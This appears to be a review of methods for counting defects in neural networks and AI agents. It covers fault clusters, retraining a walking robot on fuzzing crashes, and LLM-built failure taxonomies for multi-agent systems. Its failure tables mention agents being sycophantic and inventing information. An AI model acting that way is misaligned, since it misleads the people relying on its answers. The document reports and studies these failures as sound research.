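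Some of the correlation might exist only because the diversity score and the clusters use the same image features. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those that the networks classified correctly. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not reach significantly more fault clusters. This makes it less likely that the shared features explain the whole correlation, but clustering with different features would be a stronger check.

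Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage when they used geometric diversity to choose test inputs. Across 30 combinations of network and data, inputs chosen this way reached an average of 3.95 clusters, and randomly chosen inputs reached 4.01. Each method found about 22 mistakes. A diverse test set can contain few failures because varied inputs are not necessarily difficult.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, addressed this by searching for diverse images that the network is likely to get wrong, using its uncertainty about each answer to estimate that likelihood. Their method revealed up to 4 percentage points more of the fault clusters than the next best method. However, the clusters are based on the same image features in which the method maximises diversity.

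Other researchers now use the clusters as a standard measure of faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues applied the original software and settings to three larger networks and counted 319, 690 and 5,801 faults. They score a test set by dividing the number of faults it reveals by the number of images or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. On the largest dataset, ImageNet, their method scored 0.81 with 500 images, so it reached about 405 clusters. If many of those clusters share defects, the images revealed far fewer than 405 distinct defects.

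Zhang and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. Among 15 methods for choosing test inputs in classification tasks, DSA, which favours inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network, found the most mistakes and the most clusters. Retraining networks on the inputs it chose lowered accuracy on the remaining inputs by 0.28 percentage points on average, the worst result of the 15. Retraining on inputs chosen by geometric diversity raised accuracy by 4.31 points.

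If each cluster were a separate fault that retraining could fix, we would expect the method that reached the most clusters to help more than it did. But the result doesn't prove that the clusters are wrong. Much of the damage came from two collections of newer Android apps, where retraining on the apps DSA chose cut accuracy by 23 and 28 points. The network had misclassified nearly all of those apps, and retraining on such an unusual selection may have made it misclassify others that it had classified correctly before.

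### Fine-tuning a walking robot

Kang and colleagues ran a related experiment on an agent. They grouped the crashes by the search method that found them, so their results are evidence about whether different searches find different defects. They used only BipedalWalker, because MountainCar was too simple and training in the CARLA driving simulator would have taken more than a month.

For each method, the experiment had three stages:

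1. Collect crashes for 12 hours and split them into single steps, each recording what the robot observed, what it did and what followed.
2. Combine 10,000 of these steps with 90,000 from normal runs, and fine-tune the robot's policy on them. Each crash step is ten times as likely to be selected as a normal one, so crash steps make up about 53% of the training examples.
3. Run all six search methods on the fine-tuned robot for another 12 hours each, with the same starting scenarios and settings as before.

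The table gives the percentage change in the number of crashes that each method found. A negative number means fewer crashes.

| Fine-tuned on crashes from | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1 | −24.5 | −0.2 | −7.9 | +15.3 | −51.2 |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7 | −19.5 | −0.7 | −9.1 | +23.5 | −59.3 |
| CureFuzz | +47.8 | +26.1 | 0.0 | −13.1 | +17.6 | −57.7 |
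| G-Model | +27.6 | +15.3 | −2.4 | −14.1 | +17.6 | +2.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5 | −6.7 | −2.0 | −11.9 | −11.8 | −79.5 |
| QDFuzz | +15.1 | +30.7 | −1.5 | −19.5 | +22.4 | −41.5 |

Kang and colleagues highlight that after the agent was retrained on crashes found by QDFuzz, the quality-diversity method, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes. They attribute this reduction to the variety of the crashes used in training. But the same training increased the crashes found by random testing by 15% and those found by MDPFuzz by 31%.

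Random testing serves as a control. Training on the crashes it found cut QDFuzz's later crashes by 51.2%, compared with 41.5% for training on QDFuzz's own crashes. In all, four of the other five training sets worked better against QDFuzz than its own. The 41.5% reduction is therefore poor evidence that QDFuzz had found particular defects that the training then repaired.

If each method had found different defects, training the agent on a method's own crashes should have reduced that method's later crashes more than training on another method's crashes. This happened only with SeqDivFuzz, whose crashes fell from 85 to 75. For the other five methods, training on another method's crashes worked better. The methods may therefore have found overlapping defects even though their starting scenarios hardly overlapped, or the effects of fine-tuning may be too general to show whether the defects differed.

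SeqDivFuzz's crashes were the only training set that helped against every method. The paper's text reports reductions of 17.5% to 79.5%, but its table includes reductions as small as 2.0%. Kang and colleagues attribute the broader benefit to SeqDivFuzz discarding redundant runs. All six training sets had the same number of crash steps, so the benefit did not come from more crash data.

In the main comparison, SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed only two trajectory clusters, while QDFuzz's formed about 16. Yet retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes removed 80% of QDFuzz's, which would be surprising if each cluster were a separate defect.

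However, the same training reduced the crashes found by random testing by only 17.5%. A robot that had lost most of its defects should also have crashed much less often in random scenarios. QDFuzz creates new scenarios by changing ones it has already stored, so a small change in the robot could lead it to scenarios that cause fewer crashes and greatly reduce its count. Something other than fine-tuning had already affected that count, which was 2,418 before fine-tuning here but averaged 7,330 in the main comparison.

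By contrast, CureFuzz's count barely changed after any kind of training. In the main comparison, CureFuzz started from 1,000 scenarios and found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five repeats, which suggests that its design limits the total. If so, the count can't be used to tell whether training repaired anything.

Rerunning the original crash scenarios would avoid these problems. Testers would know which crashes had disappeared, whereas a new search finds a different set of crashes each time. Rerunning the scenarios would also be much faster than another 12-hour search.

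### Old failures replaced by new ones

Kang and colleagues ran each fine-tuned robot on a fixed set of 1,000 random scenarios. The original robot failed in 16 of them. They report the total number of failures after fine-tuning and the share of scenarios with regressions, meaning failures that the training introduced. If that share refers to all 1,000 scenarios, subtracting the number of regressions from the total gives the number of original failures that survived.

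| Fine-tuned on crashes from | Failures afterwards | New failures | Original failures that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 6 of 16 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 4 of 16 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 4 of 16 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 2 of 16 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 2 of 16 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 4 of 16 |

After retraining, between 10 and 14 of the 16 original failures disappeared, but between 9 and 20 new ones appeared, depending on which crashes the researchers used. When they used SeqDivFuzz's crashes, the robot failed exactly as often as before, but in almost entirely different scenarios.

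If a failure disappears after retraining on this task, that is only weak evidence that it shared a defect with the failures used for retraining, because most failures disappear anyway. This may be because small differences in where the robot puts its feet decide whether it falls. If so, changing the policy slightly would move the falls to other scenarios without removing the weakness that causes them.

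There are so few failures that the differences between rows may be due to chance, since a count of 16 would randomly vary by about four. The fixed scenarios and the 12-hour searches also gave conflicting results. Training on the crashes found by random testing raised the number of failures in the fixed set from 16 to 26, yet random testing then found 8% fewer crashes.

Testers could create many small variations of each original failure to tell whether retraining removed the weakness or only shifted it to similar scenarios. If the agent now succeeds in the original scenario but still fails about the same share of variations as before, the training has not removed the weakness. Testers could also retrain several copies of the agent with different random seeds and count a failure as repaired only if it disappears in most of them.

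### Predicting crashes across methods

Kang and colleagues' crash predictors were at least 93% accurate across methods, which the researchers attribute to core behaviour the crashes share. But the predictors only had to distinguish the last 25 steps before a fall from random stretches of successful runs, so the result may mean only that falls look alike.

The high accuracy also hides a difference between the methods. A predictor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.17% accurate on CureFuzz's examples and raised false alarms on only 0.24% of the safe ones, so almost all its errors were missed crashes. If 30% of the examples were crashes, as in the full dataset, it missed about 22% of those crashes.

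In the opposite direction, a predictor trained on CureFuzz's crashes was 99.67% accurate on random testing's examples and missed almost none of the crashes. CureFuzz may therefore have found some kinds of fall that were rare or absent among random testing's crashes. These falls could come from another defect, or from the same weakness looking different on unusual terrain.

Predictors trained on earlier parts of each run would be more informative. If a predictor could still detect another method's crashes from the steps before the robot became unstable, the two methods' crashes would at least share the behaviour that led to the loss of balance. But two different defects might begin with the same behaviour, so retraining would still be the more direct test.

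### Repairs that are too narrow or too broad

Retraining on one group of failures can leave others with the same cause unfixed. If the warehouse robot is retrained on late-braking crashes from only one aisle, it may learn only to stop at that shelf. Late-braking crashes elsewhere would continue, and the testers would count two defects instead of one. Varying the aisle, load and speed in the training scenarios makes this less likely.

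Kang and colleagues think something similar happened with CureFuzz, and they call it overfitting to CureFuzz. Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes made the robot fail more often in random testing. But CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after the retraining, so there is no sign that the robot improved even on the crashes it had trained on. An improvement could have been hidden by an apparent limit on how many crashes CureFuzz finds. The retraining could also have damaged the robot's general ability to walk, which would explain the result without any overfitting to CureFuzz.

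Testers first need to check whether retraining reduced failures in the group they trained on. If training on low-obstacle crashes does not reduce those crashes, testers learn nothing from its effect on other groups. The crashes may have several causes, the training may have been too short, or the robot's sensors may not provide the information it needs.

Retraining on one group of failures can also remove failures that have a different cause. A warehouse robot that learned to drive at half speed would have more time to brake and might also detect low obstacles before reaching them. Both groups of crashes would then disappear, and testers would count one defect instead of two. In ordinary software, the rule that a repair must be minimal is meant to prevent this mistake, but developers have no simple way to apply it to retraining.

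They can check for an overly broad fix by measuring how the robot performs on ordinary deliveries. If it now takes twice as long, the training has probably changed its general style of driving. They can also test the robot at several points during training. If late-braking crashes disappear after a little training, but low-obstacle crashes disappear only once the robot has become slow everywhere, the two groups probably have different causes.

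Many failing cells in Mazouni and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment may have come from crashes at one edge of the terrain. The same test could show whether those cells share a defect. Testers could retrain one copy of the lander on crashes from half of the failing cells and a control copy on ordinary landings, then rerun the recorded crashes from the other half with both. If the first copy avoided many more of those crashes than the control did, and still landed normally elsewhere, many of the failing cells would probably share a defect.

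## Labels from experts and language models, and logs of agents in use

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and a company that runs someone else's agent may not be able to retrain it at all. Many teams therefore read the failures and name what went wrong in each one. Language models can now do much of this reading, which makes it practical even for thousands of runs. The result is usually a taxonomy, an organised list of named categories such as "braked too late", and it is easy to mistake the number of categories for the number of defects.

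### From failed runs to named categories

Most of these studies use some version of the same procedure:

1. A person or a model reads each failed run and describes what went wrong.
2. An algorithm or a language model groups similar descriptions.
3. A language model names each group, and researchers merge names that overlap.
4. The researchers compare some of the labels with labels that people chose.

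For the warehouse robot, the first step might produce the description "hit the shelf because it braked too late with a heavy load". Whoever groups the descriptions then has to decide whether a heavy load makes this a separate category.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model half of a puzzle each and had them work on it by exchanging messages. Another model wrote 700 descriptions of failed conversations from an instruction that suggested no causes. The researchers then used k-means to group the descriptions by the words they contained. They banned the model that named the groups from using general words such as "verification" and "share", because it might otherwise have given different mistakes the same vague name.

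They chose 16 clusters, the smallest number at which each cluster came mainly from one of three families of puzzle. This rule can cause over-counting. If the agents skip the same check in a maze and in a scheduling puzzle, one description will mention walls and the other meetings, so the mistake will probably appear in two clusters. Each of the 16 clusters has a different puzzle as its most common source, so the clusters may reflect the puzzles as much as the mistakes.

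Sun, Wang and colleagues then sorted the 16 clusters into four problems: stating facts that neither agent had been given, not asking the partner for missing facts, not combining the two halves, and not rechecking the answer. They took this division from an existing theory of how people reach a shared understanding in conversation, so the final count of four comes partly from the theory.

### Robot failures and an expert taxonomy

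A stronger check is to compare the categories with a list that experts made independently. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) made this comparison for robot failures in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Their method selects images from around the moment of failure, skipping any that look much like the last one selected. A vision-language model then explains the cause of each failure. A language model sorts the explanations into categories several times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and merges the results into one taxonomy.

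The test used recordings of robots doing kitchen tasks, for which experts had defined eight kinds of failure. A language model scored the similarity of each discovered category to each expert category from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues then computed two averages:

- Cluster precision takes each discovered category's similarity to its closest expert category and averages the results.
- Taxonomy coverage takes each expert category's similarity to its closest discovered category and averages the results.

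The merged taxonomy had a precision of 0.920 and a coverage of 1.000, so every expert category had a full match. Taxonomies from a single set of instructions averaged 0.818 for precision and 0.900 for coverage.

Like the purity and coverage scores for image clusters, neither measure penalises splitting one category into several. For example, a model might list the warehouse robot's late braking with heavy loads and with light loads as two failures. Neither score would fall if the scorer accepted both as full matches for the experts' single category. Gupta and colleagues' full grid of similarities shows a nearly one-to-one match with the expert list, which is better evidence against over-counting than either average.

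These scores compare lists of categories, and the explanations of individual failures were less reliable. A language model judged that the explanations agreed with the experts' for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those on a real robot. Explaining these failures was also easier than the task many engineers face, because the time of each failure was already known. A taxonomy can still be complete if many explanations are wrong, since a few correct ones may be enough to create each category. But the number of failures in each category would then be unreliable.

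The explanations came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five general models in the comparison. Newer models would probably do better.

### How often labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement between labellers as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers each label 30 of the warehouse robot's crashes as late braking and 10 as low obstacles, and they agree on 36 of the 40, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which makes kappa about 0.73. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

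Cemri and colleagues released MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. It is one of the best-known taxonomies of failures in teams of language-model agents, and it sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), its creators developed it from 150 runs with the help of expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The full collection has 1,642 runs from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and a language model labeled them.

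Other studies report lower agreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues asked four experts to check 100 conversations for the four problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates.

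| Study | Labellers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Experts, on 14 kinds of failure | κ = 0.88 |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | Four experts, on four problems | κ = 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | A model and the experts' majority | κ = 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Pitre and colleagues | People, on broad categories | Jaccard 0.82 |
| Pitre and colleagues | People, on detailed labels | Jaccard 0.73 |
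| Pitre and colleagues | Automatic labels and agreed human labels | F1 = 0.91 (broad), 0.84 (detailed) |

The Jaccard score is the number of labels two people both chose, divided by the number that either chose. Neither Jaccard nor F1 corrects for chance agreement, so those rows can't be compared directly with the kappas. In the study by Pitre and colleagues, both scores fall when the labels become more detailed. A longer list may separate more defects, but people apply it less consistently.

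Good agreement also doesn't ensure that a category will be useful on other systems. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST's original labelling instructions with a newer model, which found system-design failures in 88.2% of conversations before training and 88.3% afterwards. A label this common does little to separate one defect from another. A taxonomy can also lack a suitable category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that did not fit any single MAST entry well, in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint.

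Even perfect agreement would show only that people can apply the labels consistently. Two engineers could agree every time on whether a warehouse robot hit a shelf or a pallet, giving a kappa of 1, but their labels would not show whether the robot braked late or failed to detect the obstacle.

### One set of failures, several counts

Pitre and colleagues started with six broad categories and used language models to find narrower ones. They clustered the descriptions that did not fit any existing label and divided any label with more than 600 distinct descriptions. They report 6 parent categories, 11 child categories and 26 leaf labels from 3,211 failed debates.

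The paper's list of definitions puts the 26 labels directly under the six parents and divides the three most common labels into the 11 others, although these names suggest that each level divides the one above it. Replacing the three divided labels with those 11 gives 34 labels, so a reader could count 6, 26 or 34 kinds of failure in the same debates.

The researchers split the larger labels without testing whether the failures in each had different causes. Under the same rule, a common defect would be more likely than a rare one to be split into several labels.

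Pitre and colleagues also measured how many failed debates someone would need to read to find all the labels. They drew ten random samples of each size below the full collection. Samples of 50 debates were enough to recover every parent and child category, but recovering the leaf labels took many more debates.

| Failed debates in the sample | Leaf labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
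| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

The curve rises quickly at first because some labels are common. In 1,993 of the debates, agents kept a mistaken interpretation after a correction appeared. Only five debates had the label for refusing to revise a position, and only one had the label for sycophancy, or deferring to others without judging the answer independently. A random sample of 50 debates would have less than a one in ten chance of including any of those five. Developers could reasonably use a small sample to decide which common problems to work on, but not to rule out rare ones.

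The curve had to reach 100% because the labels came from the same 3,211 debates. It measures how quickly a sample reproduces the finished list, so it can't show whether the list is complete. The model was also instructed to drop tiny one-off categories when merging labels, which removes many of the single sightings that a Good-Turing estimate needs.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merged categories on a larger scale, reducing more than sixty named categories from 27 papers on language-model agents to six. For example, it merged inventing a software function's name with making the wrong number of function calls, because both involve identifying the right tool. One of the six covers flawed benchmarks, which are problems with the measurement rather than an agent.

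Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries between categories differently, but they are somewhat reassured that several of the papers had independently made similar distinctions. This is a fair argument that the categories help people organise the research, but it does not make the categories defects, because the 27 papers cover many different agents. Two agents that both invent function names may need entirely different fixes.

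### When a label is not the cause

A mistake in a failed run may have had no effect on the outcome. To check this, Pitre and colleagues looked for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones. Someone who reads only failed debates could blame the failure on a reasoning error that the debaters would normally have overcome.

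Some other labels were much more common in failed debates. For example, agents kept a mistaken interpretation in 60% of the failures but only 8% of the successes. Part of such gaps may come from the labelling, because the model was given the outcomes of the failed debates but not of the successful ones. The definitions also affect the gaps. A "recovery failure" means that the group did not repair an error or keep the better answer, which is true of almost any debate that ends with a wrong answer, so most failed debates would be expected to have this label, and 94.9% did.

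The categories also overlap. The published counts imply that the average failed debate belongs to 3.3 of the six parent categories, so adding up the categories counts many debates several times. In an experiment on two sets of questions, giving the agents access to supporting evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Groups also agreed too early or kept a mistaken interpretation less often. This suggests that some failures with different labels shared a cause, although access to evidence may be too broad a fix to show that a single defect caused them.

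Sun, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether their labels identified causes. They gave the agents four extra instructions, one for each problem, then repeated the experiment, leaving out one instruction each time. Dividing the puzzle between two agents had lowered performance, and the table shows how much of that loss the agents recovered with each set of instructions.

| Extra instructions | Lost performance recovered |
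|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| All except using only facts with a source | 28% |
| All except asking the partner for facts | 18% |
| All except combining the two halves | 36% |
| All except rechecking the answer | 10% |

Someone relying on the labels alone would have set different priorities. Failure to combine the two halves was the strongest predictor of lost performance, and once the researchers accounted for it, failure to recheck predicted almost no further loss. But leaving out the instruction to recheck removed most of the benefit, while leaving out the instruction to combine the halves made little difference.

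The figures are uncertain by 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction. An instruction to recheck the answer might also make agents combine the halves, which would make the separate instruction to combine them redundant. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a fix just because its label predicts failure. The labels also left some failures unexplained, as 12.8% of the failed conversations had none of the four problems.

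### Categories chosen before reading

A model may also find the causes that its instructions lead it to look for. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used language models to explain failures on Agents' Last Exam, their benchmark of professional tasks done on a computer. They examined the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, in two stages:

1. OpenAI's Codex read each run's records and wrote a summary that cited evidence for every claim. It had to separate confirmed errors from suspected causes. To limit the cost, it did not read the full transcript.
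2. GPT-4o read each summary and chose from a preset list of causes.

After leaving out runs that had exhausted their time or resources, they obtained these shares:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| Incomplete or abandoned work | 17% |
| Wrong output format | 10% |
| Implementation bug | 8% |
| Invented information | 6% |
| Trouble with a graphical interface | 4% |

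GPT-4o had instructions to label a mistake as a knowledge gap if an expert in the field would have avoided it. An expert would avoid most mistakes, so this rule could lead GPT-4o to overuse the label. It still chose "wrong strategy" more often, though the instructions reserved that label for choices that a lack of knowledge about the field did not explain.

The paper's main text still calls domain knowledge the dominant bottleneck, because it adds failures of understanding to failures of approach, which together make up about three quarters of the total. The difference between the two matters for repair, because specialist training material may not help an agent that knows the field but ignores the task's constraints or stops early. Sun, Han and colleagues do not report a comparison with human labels, so the percentages are best treated as one model's classification of another model's summaries.

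Pitre and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy had imposed categories on the failures. They asked annotators to describe what had gone wrong in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% matched one of the detailed labels and 98.1% matched a broad category. This is reassuring, but the researchers did the matching themselves, and almost any description can fit a list whose categories are broad enough.

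### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers may also need to know where in a run the mistake happened. Pitre and colleagues used a language model to label debates for early agreement twice, with nearly identical instructions each time. In 81.2% of debates, the two labels matched on whether early agreement had occurred (a kappa of 0.62). When both labels marked it as present, they gave the same starting round 80.6% of the time.

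These figures measure consistency, so both sets of labels could still be wrong. The task was also fairly easy, since a debate had at most five rounds, whereas some agents take hundreds of steps. Re-running a failed scenario with one decision changed would test more directly whether that decision mattered.

Another approach groups single steps instead of whole runs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a tool that the company Rival built to do this for language-model agents. A step can be a message, a tool call or the tool's response. In its simplest form, Taxi converts each step's text to an embedding, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. It then assigns new steps to the nearest cluster. The method can handle millions of steps because a language model does not have to read every one.

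Users can also define clusters by patterns in the text, such as a particular error message. For categories that depend on meaning, an experimental version has a cheaper model choose among written definitions or "none of these".

Taxi groups steps from successful runs as well as failed ones, which can reveal problems that a test oracle would miss. An agent that repeats an unnecessary search in thousands of runs may still finish every task, so an oracle that checks only the result would pass it. Developers can also treat each run as a sequence of clusters and look for unusual sequences.

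But the number of step clusters doesn't measure the number of failures or defects, because a failing run may pass through twenty clusters that also appear in successful runs. If the warehouse robot's log had a braking cluster, for example, that cluster would contain both normal and late stops, and only the timing would show the defect. Dar also warns that long steps are hard to cluster well, and that an old taxonomy may fit new behaviour poorly.

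### Which failures reach the logs

Logs of agents in use show how often users encounter each problem, which helps developers decide what to fix first. A search is less useful for this because the number of failures it finds depends partly on what it covered.

For the same reason, logs can miss defects that a search would find. If the warehouse robot's first customers keep their floors clear, the logs will contain no collisions with low obstacles until a customer leaves a pallet in an aisle. Users may also avoid tasks that an agent does badly, which would make its worst failures look rare.

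In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the kitchen failures were mostly simulated, and the office robot drove through a simulated building. For driving, they used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, because no collection of failures by self-driving cars was publicly available. Despite the paper's title, none of this data came from logs of a deployed AI product. The categories they found in the videos closely matched an existing US government classification of crashes. This suggests that the method can organise real recordings, but the defects of an automated driver could be quite different.

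### Why engineers want readable categories

Engineers can often use a category without knowing whether it corresponds to exactly one defect. Gupta and colleagues' office robot crashed in places with features such as glass doors, blank walls and thin objects that stuck out. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 extra samples, concentrated in places with such features, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly through the building reduced it only to 34%.

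This is strong evidence that the categories were useful. With only a numbered cluster of trajectories, the engineers would still have needed to work out where to collect data. Adding the category descriptions to the instructions of a separate monitoring model also raised its F1 score for detecting failures from 54% to 71% on driving videos like those used to find the categories.

The training experiment used data for several categories at once, so it does not show how many defects the robot had. A blank wall and a glass door might both confuse the robot because it judges distance badly when there is little visible detail. Retraining the robot only near blank walls would help test this.
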